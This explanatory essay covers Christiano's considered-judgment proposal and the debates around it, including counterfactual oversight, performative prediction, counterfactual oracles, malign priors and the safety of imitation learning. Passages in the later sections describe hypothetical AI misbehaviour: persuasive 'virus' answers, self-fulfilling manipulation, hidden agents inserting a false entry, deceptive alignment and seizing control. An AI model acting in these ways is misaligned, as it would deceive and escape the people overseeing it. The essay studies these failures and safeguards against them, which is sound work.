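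Whenever the system needs feedback, it tosses a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the system consults the human, whose reply can arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if the coin landed heads.

The question "What would the farmer have said if the machine had asked him?" is usually counterfactual, because the machine usually didn't ask him. The coin lets the predictor answer a conditional question instead, "Given that the coin comes up heads, what will the farmer say?", and every consultation provides an example. The two questions have the same answer if the coin toss is unrelated to everything else that affects his reply.

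If the machine consulted the farmer only on quiet winter days, the log would contain only decisions he made when little was happening, and Predict would have to extrapolate to the harvest. If a random coin determines when the machine consults him, harvest decisions enter the log roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for much the same reason, so that the patients who get the treatment don't differ systematically from those who don't.

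Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this with ordinary supervised learning, in which engineers label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The examples may become outdated or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. A natural remedy is to keep labeling a random sample of real cases after deployment. In Christiano's version, the random choice comes after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict the choice, the cases used for training can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

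This is a strong guarantee about averages, but it doesn't help much with rare cases. If a kind of decision comes up once in 10,000 questions and the consultation rate is 1%, the person will see an example about once every million questions. The system could handle all of these decisions badly for a long time before anyone found out. Christiano thinks the full method is overkill for most present uses, and values it mainly as evidence that these problems needn't make supervised learning fail in more extreme cases.

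Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, breaks the same idea into supervised training, continued learning and random selection. He also requires that whoever provides the correct answer do so without any influence from the system's output. Considered judgment can't fully meet this condition, because the person calls J while working and J's outputs can influence their answers. The coin keeps the training questions representative but doesn't prevent this influence.

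### What the consultations cost

If 1% of questions lead to a consultation, 10,000 questions produce about 100 consultations. At three days each, these take 300 person-days, which is more than a normal working year.

Under the scheme with markers, only about 50 of these consultations would add an answer to the log. If top-level questions make up 1% of training, as in the illustration, the expected number of these answers that address top-level questions is 0.5. The person would work for more than a year and probably record no answers to the kind of question on which the machine acts. Reserving half of the training for top-level questions would raise the expected number to 25.

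With the counterfactual loop, however, the machine never has to wait for the person, and one person can oversee many machines. Christiano imagines a warehouse with thousands of machines, whose overseer carefully reviews only a few decisions a day. The overseer can also be a group, and he mentions a democracy as one possibility, though he admits this would raise practical issues.

Lowering the consultation rate would save more. At 0.001%, 10,000 questions would trigger 0.1 consultations on average. Christiano argues against lowering the rate to zero because an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do, and because the predictor needs examples to learn from.

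He considers the first a weak requirement, since it applies to the overseer and not to each machine. The second depends on how well the predictor uses other evidence. Someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen anyone drop a box. A sophisticated predictor could similarly learn from a person's emails or conversations, while a weak one may need to consult the person often. The machine could also consult the person more often when its predictions are uncertain.

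### If the person can't stay

Consulting the person during use works only if they are still there and able to judge. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* explores how to finish training before the real questions arrive. Christiano imagines people training the system each morning and letting it run without oversight for the rest of the day.

The difficulty is that the system may be able to distinguish today's questions from its examples, which are all older. Suppose it gets an observation dated 29 November but can infer from the position of the sun that the real date is 30 November. It has to predict what a person would have said about this observation on the morning of the 29th, when nobody could have seen it. Christiano isn't sure what the system should do.

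To address this, he adds two more learning systems:

- A distinguisher guesses whether an observation comes from training or from real use. If it is very confident that an observation couldn't have come from training, the machine stops and warns the user.
- A synthesizer makes up observations for the morning's training and scores well when the distinguisher mistakes them for real ones.

If the synthesizer works well, people can train the system on a convincing imitation of the coming day's questions. The scheme with markers also generates its questions, but has no separate distinguisher to check them.

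Some observations are almost impossible to imitate. In Christiano's example, the pope publishes a message every morning with the date and a cryptographic signature. No synthesizer could forge the signature, so every fake would be easy to spot. Christiano suggests a censor that hides as little of each observation as possible while making it pass for training data. It could remove the signature and leave the rest readable.

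The scheme works only if the hidden part doesn't matter to the decision. If the question is whether the message is genuine, the censor has removed the evidence needed to answer it. Christiano says the scheme isn't very good, and he offers it to show that there is no fundamental obstacle to training without an overseer available.

### Acting on the answers

J's output is only a file, so the machine needs a way to turn it into actions, and the Arbital post on assistants describes one. The user answers a command with a list of further commands, and the machine carries out any that are primitive, such as displaying a picture or sending a message. For each of the others, it predicts the list the user would have given, and it repeats the process until only primitive commands remain.

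Suppose the command is "Which direction is home?" In a consultation, the user has the assistant display a map and sees that home is two miles to the northwest. They then enter two commands, one to display an arrow pointing northwest and one to say "Northwest". Without a consultation, the assistant has to predict these two commands, so it needs context, in this case the user's location.

When a decision depends on a fact nobody knows, J's answer may be that the machine should run an experiment. Christiano points out that it wouldn't help to define considered judgment so that the person knows the result of every possible experiment, because the machine doesn't have those results and would still have to run the experiment before acting on the answer. He treats the results of sufficiently complex computations as empirical facts too.

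Whether J outputs an instruction for the machine to run an experiment depends on how the person handles consultations. Suppose the farmer will sell the field if its soil is poor and keep it otherwise, and there is a 70% chance that the soil is poor. In a consultation, he has three days, so he could test the soil himself and write down the correct decision. When there is no consultation, nobody tests the soil, so Predict has only the odds and outputs "sell" 70% of the time and "keep" 30% of the time, whatever the soil is like.

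This output is the right decision with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The machine would do better to ignore J and always sell, which is right 70% of the time. Predict has made no error, since its probabilities are exactly those of the farmer's answer given what the log contains.

The farmer can avoid this by writing an answer that makes sense for a machine that hasn't seen the test result: "Have the soil tested, then ask again." Predict can forecast that answer without knowing anything about the soil. The machine then orders the test, adds the result to the log and puts the question to J again. If the test costs more than the field is worth, the farmer can instead tell the machine to sell without testing.

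## Wrong answers that persuade, spread or make themselves true

A consultation can't reveal a mistake that the farmer's real answer also contains, and J can cause such mistakes. If J gives him a persuasive falsehood while he works, he may write it down. The falsehood then enters the log and influences what J returns next time.

### Christiano's virus

*Implementing our considered judgment* describes an extreme case in which J answers every question with the same file, V, and anyone who reads V answers their own question with V. Christiano calls V a virus. This J satisfies J = R[J], so by definition it reflects the person's considered judgment.

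He thinks this outcome is unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't answer those with a complicated virus. It's also unclear whether any file could affect its readers in this way. He finds unexpected and harmful answers more plausible when people rely on brute-force search or on questions that depend on each other in a circle. The influence of such answers could also spread between related questions without V copying itself exactly.

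For the farmer, V might be a false but persuasive theory that land prices are about to collapse. He asks J about wheat, his debts and his neighbor's plans, and each reply applies the theory to a new subject. The replies seem to confirm one another, so he too writes an answer based on the theory.

### How a fixed point optimizes

The shortcut for finding the best option shows how such a theory could take over. In the shortcut, the person compares an option they found themselves with J's answer. The argument that J must always return the best option applies to any option that would win this comparison, even if the option isn't good.

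Let e be the probability that a fresh search finds V, and q the probability that J returns V. If V always wins the comparison, the fixed-point condition is

q = q + (1 − q)e

As before, this forces q = 1 if e is above zero.

This is very useful if V is a correct proof that the person would find once in a million attempts, because J then returns it every time. But J also returns V every time if V is merely the most persuasive answer, even if nobody is trying to find persuasive falsehoods. Any J that returns V less often isn't a fixed point, because it changes when the person works with it.

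The change can be slow. If J initially never returns V, applying R n times raises the probability of V to 1 − (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a million, this probability is about 0.1% after a thousand applications and 63% after a million.

### What a weak check achieves

As an illustration, suppose V is bad and the person checks their answer before writing it down. The check catches V with probability d, in which case they write something else. V now has to turn up and also pass the check:

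q = (1 − d)(q + (1 − q)e)

Solving for q gives

q = (1 − d)e / (d + e − de).

If e is one in a million and d is 1%, q is about 0.0001. A check that misses V 99 times out of 100 therefore reduces its probability from certainty to one in ten thousand, because V has to pass the check in every round to remain in J's answers. V is still about a hundred times as likely as it would be in a single unaided search.

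The value of q depends on how d compares with e. If they are equal, q is about one half, and if d is a thousandth of e, q is about 99.9%. Even a rare falsehood can therefore dominate if catching it is harder than finding it.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, so that V has the same chance of being caught each time. This is optimistic, since the same person does every check and may have the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 99% chance that V exploits such a blind spot and always passes, and a 1% chance that it doesn't and is always caught. A single check still catches V 1% of the time on average, but V now takes over with probability 99% instead of 0.01%.

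### Christiano's safeguards

Christiano suggests four precautions. The person can ask J before each step whether it might introduce an error, and can ask whether reading an answer would lead them into a mistake. They can also repeat checks and comparisons in different ways, and they can work very slowly and spread a large problem over many questions.

A hundred independent checks that each catch V 1% of the time will together catch it about 63% of the time, which reduces q to about six in ten million. If the checks share a blind spot, a hundred are no better than one, so Christiano's advice to vary them is essential. For example, the farmer could test the theory of land prices against old sales records instead of rereading the argument.

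Another weakness of screening answers before reading them is that the person also asks J the screening question. If J returns V for everything, it also returns V when asked whether V is safe to read. We can model this by assuming that the check works only when the reply to the screening question isn't V, which lowers the chance of catching V from d to d(1 − q). With the same numbers, the equation has two solutions, q ≈ 0.0001 and q = 1, so the virus is again a fixed point, but an unstable one. If J returns even a few healthy answers, their share initially grows by about 1% each time R is applied.

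Slow work makes each step easier to check, but it adds steps that can go wrong. Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where correction helps only if it removes errors faster than it introduces them.

Suppose each answer relies on 99 sub-answers, and a bad sub-answer ruins the final answer 0.5% of the time. If the person also introduces a new error in 0.1% of answers, the overall error rate settles at about 0.1% / (1 − 99 × 0.005), or 0.2%. If a bad sub-answer instead ruins the final answer 2% of the time, 99 × 0.02 is nearly 2, so the error rate almost doubles with each level until errors are common. Splitting a problem into more questions helps only if the person also becomes better at resisting bad sub-answers.

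Christiano suspects that careful people can stay on the right side of this threshold. He also suggests that the threshold may help explain why an adult's considered judgment could be reliable when a small child's is not. But he has no measurements to support this, and whether careful people can stay on the right side probably varies by subject.

If scrutiny isn't enough, he would restrict the person to well-founded questions, where the chain of questions always ends with someone who answers without further help. This limits the feedback. In a chain of 300 questions with no checks, V's probability rises from one in a million to only about 300 in a million.

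A deliberate search can be unsafe even when its questions are well-founded. Halving the list of 2^1000 proposals until only one remains is well-founded, but if V is on the list and wins every comparison, the search is certain to return it. If each of the 1,000 comparisons had an independent 1% chance of catching V, V's chance of being returned would fall to about 0.004%, but the checks would again be useless if they shared a blind spot.

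### Armstrong's criticism

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects to equilibrium as a standard. He lists reflective equilibrium and some of Christiano's designs among several problems that share two features.

People reach reflective equilibrium, and stop revising their moral views, when they no longer want to change them, so those views are judged only by themselves. The starting views affect where the process goes, but they aren't part of the definition of success.

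The other is that mistakes tend to cause false convergence. If the process reaches a stable state by accident, it stays there. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. This is difficult, but dropping one of the values makes it much easier, and the dropped value is then unlikely to return.

The criticism applies to J = R[J], which contains no test of whether J's answers resemble anything the person believed at the start. But in Armstrong's example one mind changes over time, whereas Christiano replays the same few days with the same person for every question. If J's answers leave out the customs of the farmer's village, he still cares about those customs when he begins the next question, and may notice the omission. The loss is permanent only if J's answers can persuade him every time (d = 0 in the formula above).

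Armstrong suggests reducing errors, specifying most of the values in advance, staying close to the starting point, or identifying the features of bad endpoints and avoiding them. Christiano's precautions mostly aim to reduce errors.

In the discussion, a commenter suggested that people shouldn't be allowed to resolve inconsistencies by simplifying their morality. Armstrong recalled proposing something similar. Another commenter pointed out that dropping a rule that treats races differently makes a person's morality simpler and more consistent, so a ban on simplification could prevent moral progress.

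### Predictions that change what they predict

An answer can also become true because people act on it, even if it contains no false argument. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) describes Chris, a coma patient whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of this prediction, and Chris dies. The prediction is accurate, but nobody learns whether he would have recovered with treatment.

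Predictions can also make themselves false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. So many drivers then take that route that it is no longer the fastest. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students graduate, which would make the prediction wrong.

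In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong shows how far feedback can move a prediction. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the donation before handing it over. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of zero, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. In both cases, the amount on the original cheque makes no difference.

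A small bias in how the farmer uses J would have the same effect. Suppose he always writes "sell" when J returns "sell", but also writes "sell" 1% of the time when J returns "keep". If J returns "sell" with probability p, he writes "sell" with probability p + 0.01(1 − p). This is the virus equation with e = 0.01, so the only fixed point is p = 1, and J returns "sell" with certainty whatever the field is worth.

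Armstrong concedes that real donors are rarely so sensitive to predictions. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI predicts that a profitable company will make no profit next year, its owner may close it, which makes the prediction true. If the AI predicts an enormous profit, the owner may cancel everything except the one risky project that could produce it. Both predictions could be accurate even if the AI intended neither result.

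### What research on performative prediction has established

Predictions that influence their own outcomes are called performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, machine-learning research on performative prediction began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The paper's central idea is a distribution map, which assigns to each predictive model the data that would result from using it.

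A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that it causes. It is then a fixed point of retraining, because retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it makes smaller errors on the data it causes than any other model makes on the data that the other model causes. In general, neither property implies the other.

Stable models are usually easier to find. Repeated retraining leads to one under suitable smoothness conditions, including that the world doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that any online algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its regret per prediction shrinks toward zero, converges to stability. A system can therefore reach a fixed point just by learning well, even if nobody designed it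 to look for one.

This is encouraging for Christiano, who also relies on learning to find a fixed point. But the basic theory assumes the world responds to each model as if it were the first. Christiano's definition makes a similar assumption by replaying the same days, whereas a real person remembers earlier consultations and may trust J more or less because of them.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI predicts a run with probability p, the actual probability is

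f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. If the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that results from publishing it, any forecast that starts below 60% moves toward 10%, and any that starts above 60% moves toward 90%. The starting forecast can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

Scoring the AI on accuracy doesn't solve this. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Under one such rule, the quadratic score, an accurate forecast of probability p scores p² + (1 − p)² on average. That is 0.82 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.52 at 60%. An accurate forecast therefore scores higher when the outcome is more predictable, whether the bank is likely to survive or fail.

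When forecasts affect outcomes, proper scoring rules can reward inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, because a slightly false forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

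Christiano defines Predict as sampling from a probability distribution, which doesn't involve choosing answers for their effects. But a system built to choose answers that maximize its accuracy score could raise that score by making the farmer more predictable. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns of this problem in question-answering systems generally.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary predictor would start to exploit its own influence. In 2019, AI safety researchers debated this using the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine from a story by Abram Demski. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling predictions by default, and offered a prize for a good reason to think something would go wrong.

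He thought the machine might have information about a device called the Predict-O-Matic without treating it differently from anything else in the world. It also can't base a prediction on what that prediction will be, because it hasn't made the prediction yet.

Evan Hubinger disagreed because training tends to favor simple models. A machine that has to model itself could use separate machinery for making predictions and for describing how it makes them, but using the same machinery for both is simpler. He argued that this would lead the machine to recognize the device in its model of the world as itself. John_Maxwell replied that a machine can be good at predicting its own outputs without recognizing itself as their source.

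Lukas Finnveden argued that if predictions affect the outcomes used for training, models that happen to find self-fulfilling predictions will score well, and training will select them. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the model trains only on data it can't affect and then stops learning.

Demski argued that a machine could arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behavior becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its predictions then make their behavior more regular still. Together, the person and the machine optimize for predictability, though neither has that goal. Demski added that other systems might never settle on consistent predictions.

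Christiano's training scheme meets Finnveden's condition for trouble, because the person reads J's outputs before writing the answers that enter the log. Demski's example also resembles the case of a farmer who comes to rely on J. For considered judgment, then, how much the person defers to Predict matters more than whether Predict recognizes itself.

### Counterfactual oracles

A direct way to break the loop is to train the predictor only on occasions when nobody reads its prediction. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes such a predictor, called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions.

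With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's output from everyone. This is called an erasure. An automated process later compares the hidden prediction with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and is shut down before people read its answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

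One test of this used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company earned its default profit, between 0 and 25. If people read it, the company earned 70% of its default profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the default profits almost perfectly, but its predictions remained wrong when people read them.

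For a company with a default profit of 6, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 once the prediction is published. An oracle that learned from published cases would next predict 7.8, the company would earn 8.88, and the prediction would keep rising toward 10.5, where it would be accurate. The counterfactual oracle avoids this feedback, but its answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. *Contest*, which announces a prize for good questions to ask such an oracle, acknowledges this limitation.

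The oracle also needs real outcomes to learn from. To find out whether patients like Chris would recover, doctors would have to continue treatment when the prognosis was hidden. But a commenter on Dai's post points out that if several groups run their own oracles and erase their predictions at different times, each oracle still learns from events the others have influenced. The scoring system must also be secure, and a commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone could protect it from a superintelligence.

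Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. A yes or no leaves much less room for a virus than one of Christiano's gigabyte files. But they warn that answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Someone who calls J 99 times and gets a 5-bit answer each time receives 495 bits in total.

Christiano's consultations are like erasures, except that the person still reads J's answers to other questions. If the person couldn't call J at all, J would predict only their unaided judgment.

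One compromise is to train J in layers. The first predictor learns from answers that people write without help, the second from answers they write with the first one's help, and so on. No predictor affects its own training answers, so none can make its own predictions come true. A later layer can still learn a persuasive falsehood from an earlier one. Each layer also needs its own consultations, so ten layers would take about ten times as much of the person's time as one.

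## Predictions that do not track the person, and when to ask instead

A predictor that has no influence on the farmer can still mispredict his answers. It can be almost perfectly accurate for years and then, on a question unlike the earlier ones, output something he would never have written.

### Two explanations of the same answers

Suppose the log contains 1,000 of the farmer's answers about crops, debts and machinery. One hypothesis is that he always does whatever earns the most money, and another is that he does so unless it means giving up land his grandfather cleared. None of the 1,000 questions concerned that land, so both hypotheses assigned the same probability to each answer. If the predictor started with odds of 3 to 1 for the simpler hypothesis, those odds haven't changed. When someone makes a good offer for his grandfather's field, Predict outputs "sell" three times out of four,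 although the farmer would have written "keep".

A single answer about the field would settle the matter, and another thousand about crops wouldn't help. Random consultation supplies that answer only if a question like this happens to come up. New kinds of question also keep arriving. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars, which constantly meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

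The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that this ambiguity could be catastrophic. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a predictor trained on competent people might learn the simpler idea. The best possible way to achieve X might include seizing control of everything that could interfere.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. The hypothesis that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few is a cumbersome way to do that. No human action on record looks like taking over the world just to be sure of finishing a job, so the data are also evidence against perfect optimization. This is a good answer to Krueger's extreme case, but it doesn't help with the grandfather's field, where both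 hypotheses describe an ordinary farmer.

### When the predictor expects another author

The log records whatever ends up in a file. As long as the farmer writes the entries himself, it records what he concludes. If he lets an AI system write his answer, or if an intruder edits the file, the log records the AI's answer or the intruder's instead. A predictor that expects this will output that answer, and its prediction of the file may well be accurate.

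*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a central danger of using language models as predictors. The paper proposes controlling such a model by conditioning, which means giving it observations to treat as true and having it predict what follows. The danger grows with the quality of the work requested. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a 1% chance that an AI wrote the next entry. If the entry must contain a proof that the farmer would find with a probability of one in a million and an AI with a probability of one in ten, the odds that an AI wrote it become (0.01 × 0.1) to (0.99 × 0.000001), or about 1,000 to 1. A user who asks for a brilliant answer is then in effect asking for an AI's answer, and nobody has checked that AI's goals.

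Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing observations that make a human author more likely. For example, the user can describe a setting in which advanced AI is unlikely to exist yet and ask for work that capable people could plausibly have produced. But the user can supply only observations, not facts, and a sufficiently capable AI could have faked those observations. The method also becomes less reliable as the request moves further beyond human ability. They therefore recommend it for human-level and slightly superhuman work, which is well short of what Christiano hopes to get from considered judgment.

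Christiano's scheme is further complicated because the person really works with an AI's help. The predictor has to distinguish the correct hypothesis, that the farmer reaches a judgment with J's help, from the hypothesis that J reaches it and the farmer only signs it.

Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story describes a related possibility, in which a model starts continuing its own recent outputs as if they were the opening of a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human who writes such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that writer would describe a takeover only vaguely, which is very different from carrying one out. This answer depends on the imagined author being human. If the predictor expects a real and capable AI to write the next entry, human ignorance no longer limits what the entry contains.

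### Hypotheses with agents inside them

Christiano raised a stranger possibility in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* In the universal prior, the starting point of Solomonoff induction, each candidate explanation is a program whose weight halves with every additional bit of length.

Some very short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and considers it likely that agents with preferences would appear somewhere in such a universe. These agents might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their own universe output a copy of those people's data, followed by a false entry at the moment that would benefit them most.

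*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case very close to considered judgment. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then write down their conclusions. Others use a predictor to get the conclusions early and act on its output.

Until the false entry, the agents' program predicts the log as well as the true explanation does, so their relative weight depends only on the lengths of the two programs, however long the log is. If the agents' program is 10 bits shorter, it has about 1,000 times as much weight as the true explanation. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth as much.

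Christiano argues that the explanation involving the agents need not be longer than the true one, even though it contains a conspiracy as well as the data. The true explanation has to specify the laws of physics and then where to find the log, which might be the magnetization of a small patch of a particular hard drive on a particular planet. The agents can put their copy wherever a short program can most easily read it. In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano suggests that they could write it in the universe's highest-energy events, in clumps of matter the size of stars, or on a quadrillion cameras. If a civilization decides to try this with a probability of only 1%, the explanation gets only about 7 bits longer.

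Cohen objects that the agents can study their own physics but can't see how the program turns the state of their universe into output. He imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. This leaves 3^80 (about 10^38) possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help narrow them down. Christiano replies that the agents can ignore most of these possibilities, because they would never produce anything interesting, and can aim at many of the others at once. The agents only need an output channel that is more probable than the hard drive, even if they aren't confident about it.

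Cohen's other objection is that a program could skip the agents. It could sample directly from "data on which important decisions depend", which is what the agents are trying to imitate. He gave rough estimates of what each version costs:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 |
| The program hasn't produced any output yet | 18 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
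| They decide to copy important data | 15 |
| They decide to insert a false entry | 5 |
| **Total with agents** | **96** |
| **Sampling important data directly** | **30** |

On these figures, the version with agents has less than a billion-billionth of the weight of the direct version. But the figures are guesses, and Cohen's range for the third row alone ran from 18 to 150 bits. Cohen lowered that row to 25 after Christiano questioned it. Christiano also found 20 bits for the two decisions surprisingly high, because it would mean that only one civilization in a million would try. He thought it extremely likely that a signal engineered to be easy to find would be simpler to specify than "an important prediction".

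In a later paper, Cohen and Hutter add that the agents must pick out the right log from everything they might imitate, so they still need the information that specifies its location. They also point out that if Christiano's argument worked, we should believe such agents are producing our own observations. According to the paper, Christiano considers his argument possibly, but not probably, correct for the advanced AI systems people will end up building.

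The argument depends on the difference between these estimates, which are too rough to settle it. It applies most directly to a predictor as powerful as Christiano assumes Predict is. Existing neural networks don't search through all programs and don't have enough computing power to simulate a universe. If such a hypothesis did gain weight, consulting the person at random would offer little protection, because the machine would probably have acted on the one decisive false entry before anyone compared it with the person's answer.

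### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently good imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from one. They conclude that anyone who predicts disaster has to justify every step.

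One objection is that the record shows only what people do with ordinary powers. Nobody has observed what a person would do if they could take control of everyone else, so the data don't determine how an accurate imitator would act in that position. The objection is stronger for considered judgment than for plain imitation, because J is supposed to give the person far more intellectual power than anyone in the record had.

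Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject involve part of the predictor acquiring its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. A component that makes those choices in order to predict accurately might decide to seize more computers first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the calculation it is part of, so the simplest model of their consequences ends when the calculation does. A model in which the choices also affect the outside world has an extra part that no past experience supports.

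Yudkowsky argued more recently that a system able to imitate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish between computing a plan and carrying it out. To imitate a manager who wants to manufacture computers, the predictor may work out which emails to send, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. A bare predictor only computes the plan, but Christiano's finished machine carries out J's answers, so its safety depends on those answers being the person's own.

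*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) argues that a neural network might come to contain an agent that behaves well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal afterwards. This is called deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter say that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, where a system learns to earn rewards, and don't automatically carry over to imitation. If the network imitates well, some part of it must be computing what a human would do. During training, the hidden agent can contribute only by approving that part's output, and a component that always approves could do this equally well. Training should therefore erode the agent or put its parameters to better use.

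They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because the agent and the imitating part might share parameters, depending on how the network is built. It does shift the burden of proof. But none of these replies helps when the predictor makes an unintentional error about the farmer, which seems the most likely of the failures so far.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

In each of these failures, a correct hypothesis about the person would have given a different prediction. If the predictor still gives that hypothesis some weight, the machine can use the difference as a signal to stop and ask.

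Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this into a rule and prove that it works under certain assumptions. Earlier theory covered only situations that restart, so that mistakes in one attempt don't carry over to the next. The farmer can sell his grandfather's field only once, so he needs a rule that works without restarts.

Each time the machine has to act, it does the following:

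1. It ranks its hypotheses about the person by their current weight.
2. It keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses the number α, and a smaller α keeps more hypotheses.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person and does what they choose.

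Suppose there are five hypotheses with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The third stays because 0.15 is more than a tenth of 0.95. The fourth goes because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.99, and the fifth goes too. The three that remain make these predictions:

| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
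| Third hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| What the machine does | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the three hypotheses and choose A about 82% of the time, without ever asking.

If the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the machine never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would. If the person would never do something, the machine never does it either, because the correct hypothesis gives it a probability of zero. For other actions, the total probability can be slightly higher than the person's, because the person may also choose the action when the machine asks. If the second hypothesis is correct, A is chosen in 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 84% of cases instead of 80%. The total can never be more than twice the person's own probability.

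For the grandfather's field, the hypothesis that the farmer cares only about money gives "sell" a probability of 1, and the other hypothesis gives it 0. The lowest probability that either hypothesis gives is therefore 0 for both "sell" and "keep", so the machine is certain to ask. The farmer writes "keep", which rules out the first hypothesis.

The rule also works against manipulative hypotheses, as long as the honest one stays on the list. If a manipulative hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it has about a million times the weight, so α has to be below about one in a million. Cohen and Christiano's dispute over bits therefore becomes one over how cautious the machine has to be, and a more cautious machine asks more often.

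### What the theorem promises

The main assumption is that one of the machine's hypotheses is exactly right about the person. Let w be this hypothesis's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that the hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, the chance that the machine ever drops it is at most 1%.

They also prove that the machine asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

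|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Since this sum is finite, θ can't stay above any fixed level forever, but the machine may keep asking indefinitely. If θ fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the sum of cubes would be finite, and the machine would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her choices are partly random, with a different pattern for each client. A client leaves if it becomes clear that the recommendations no longer follow that client's pattern. The machine had about half a million hypotheses about her, and α was 10^−14.

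Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the machine asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. That is 1.5% of all steps but about 4% of actual recommendations, because no client needed anything in five-eighths of the steps.

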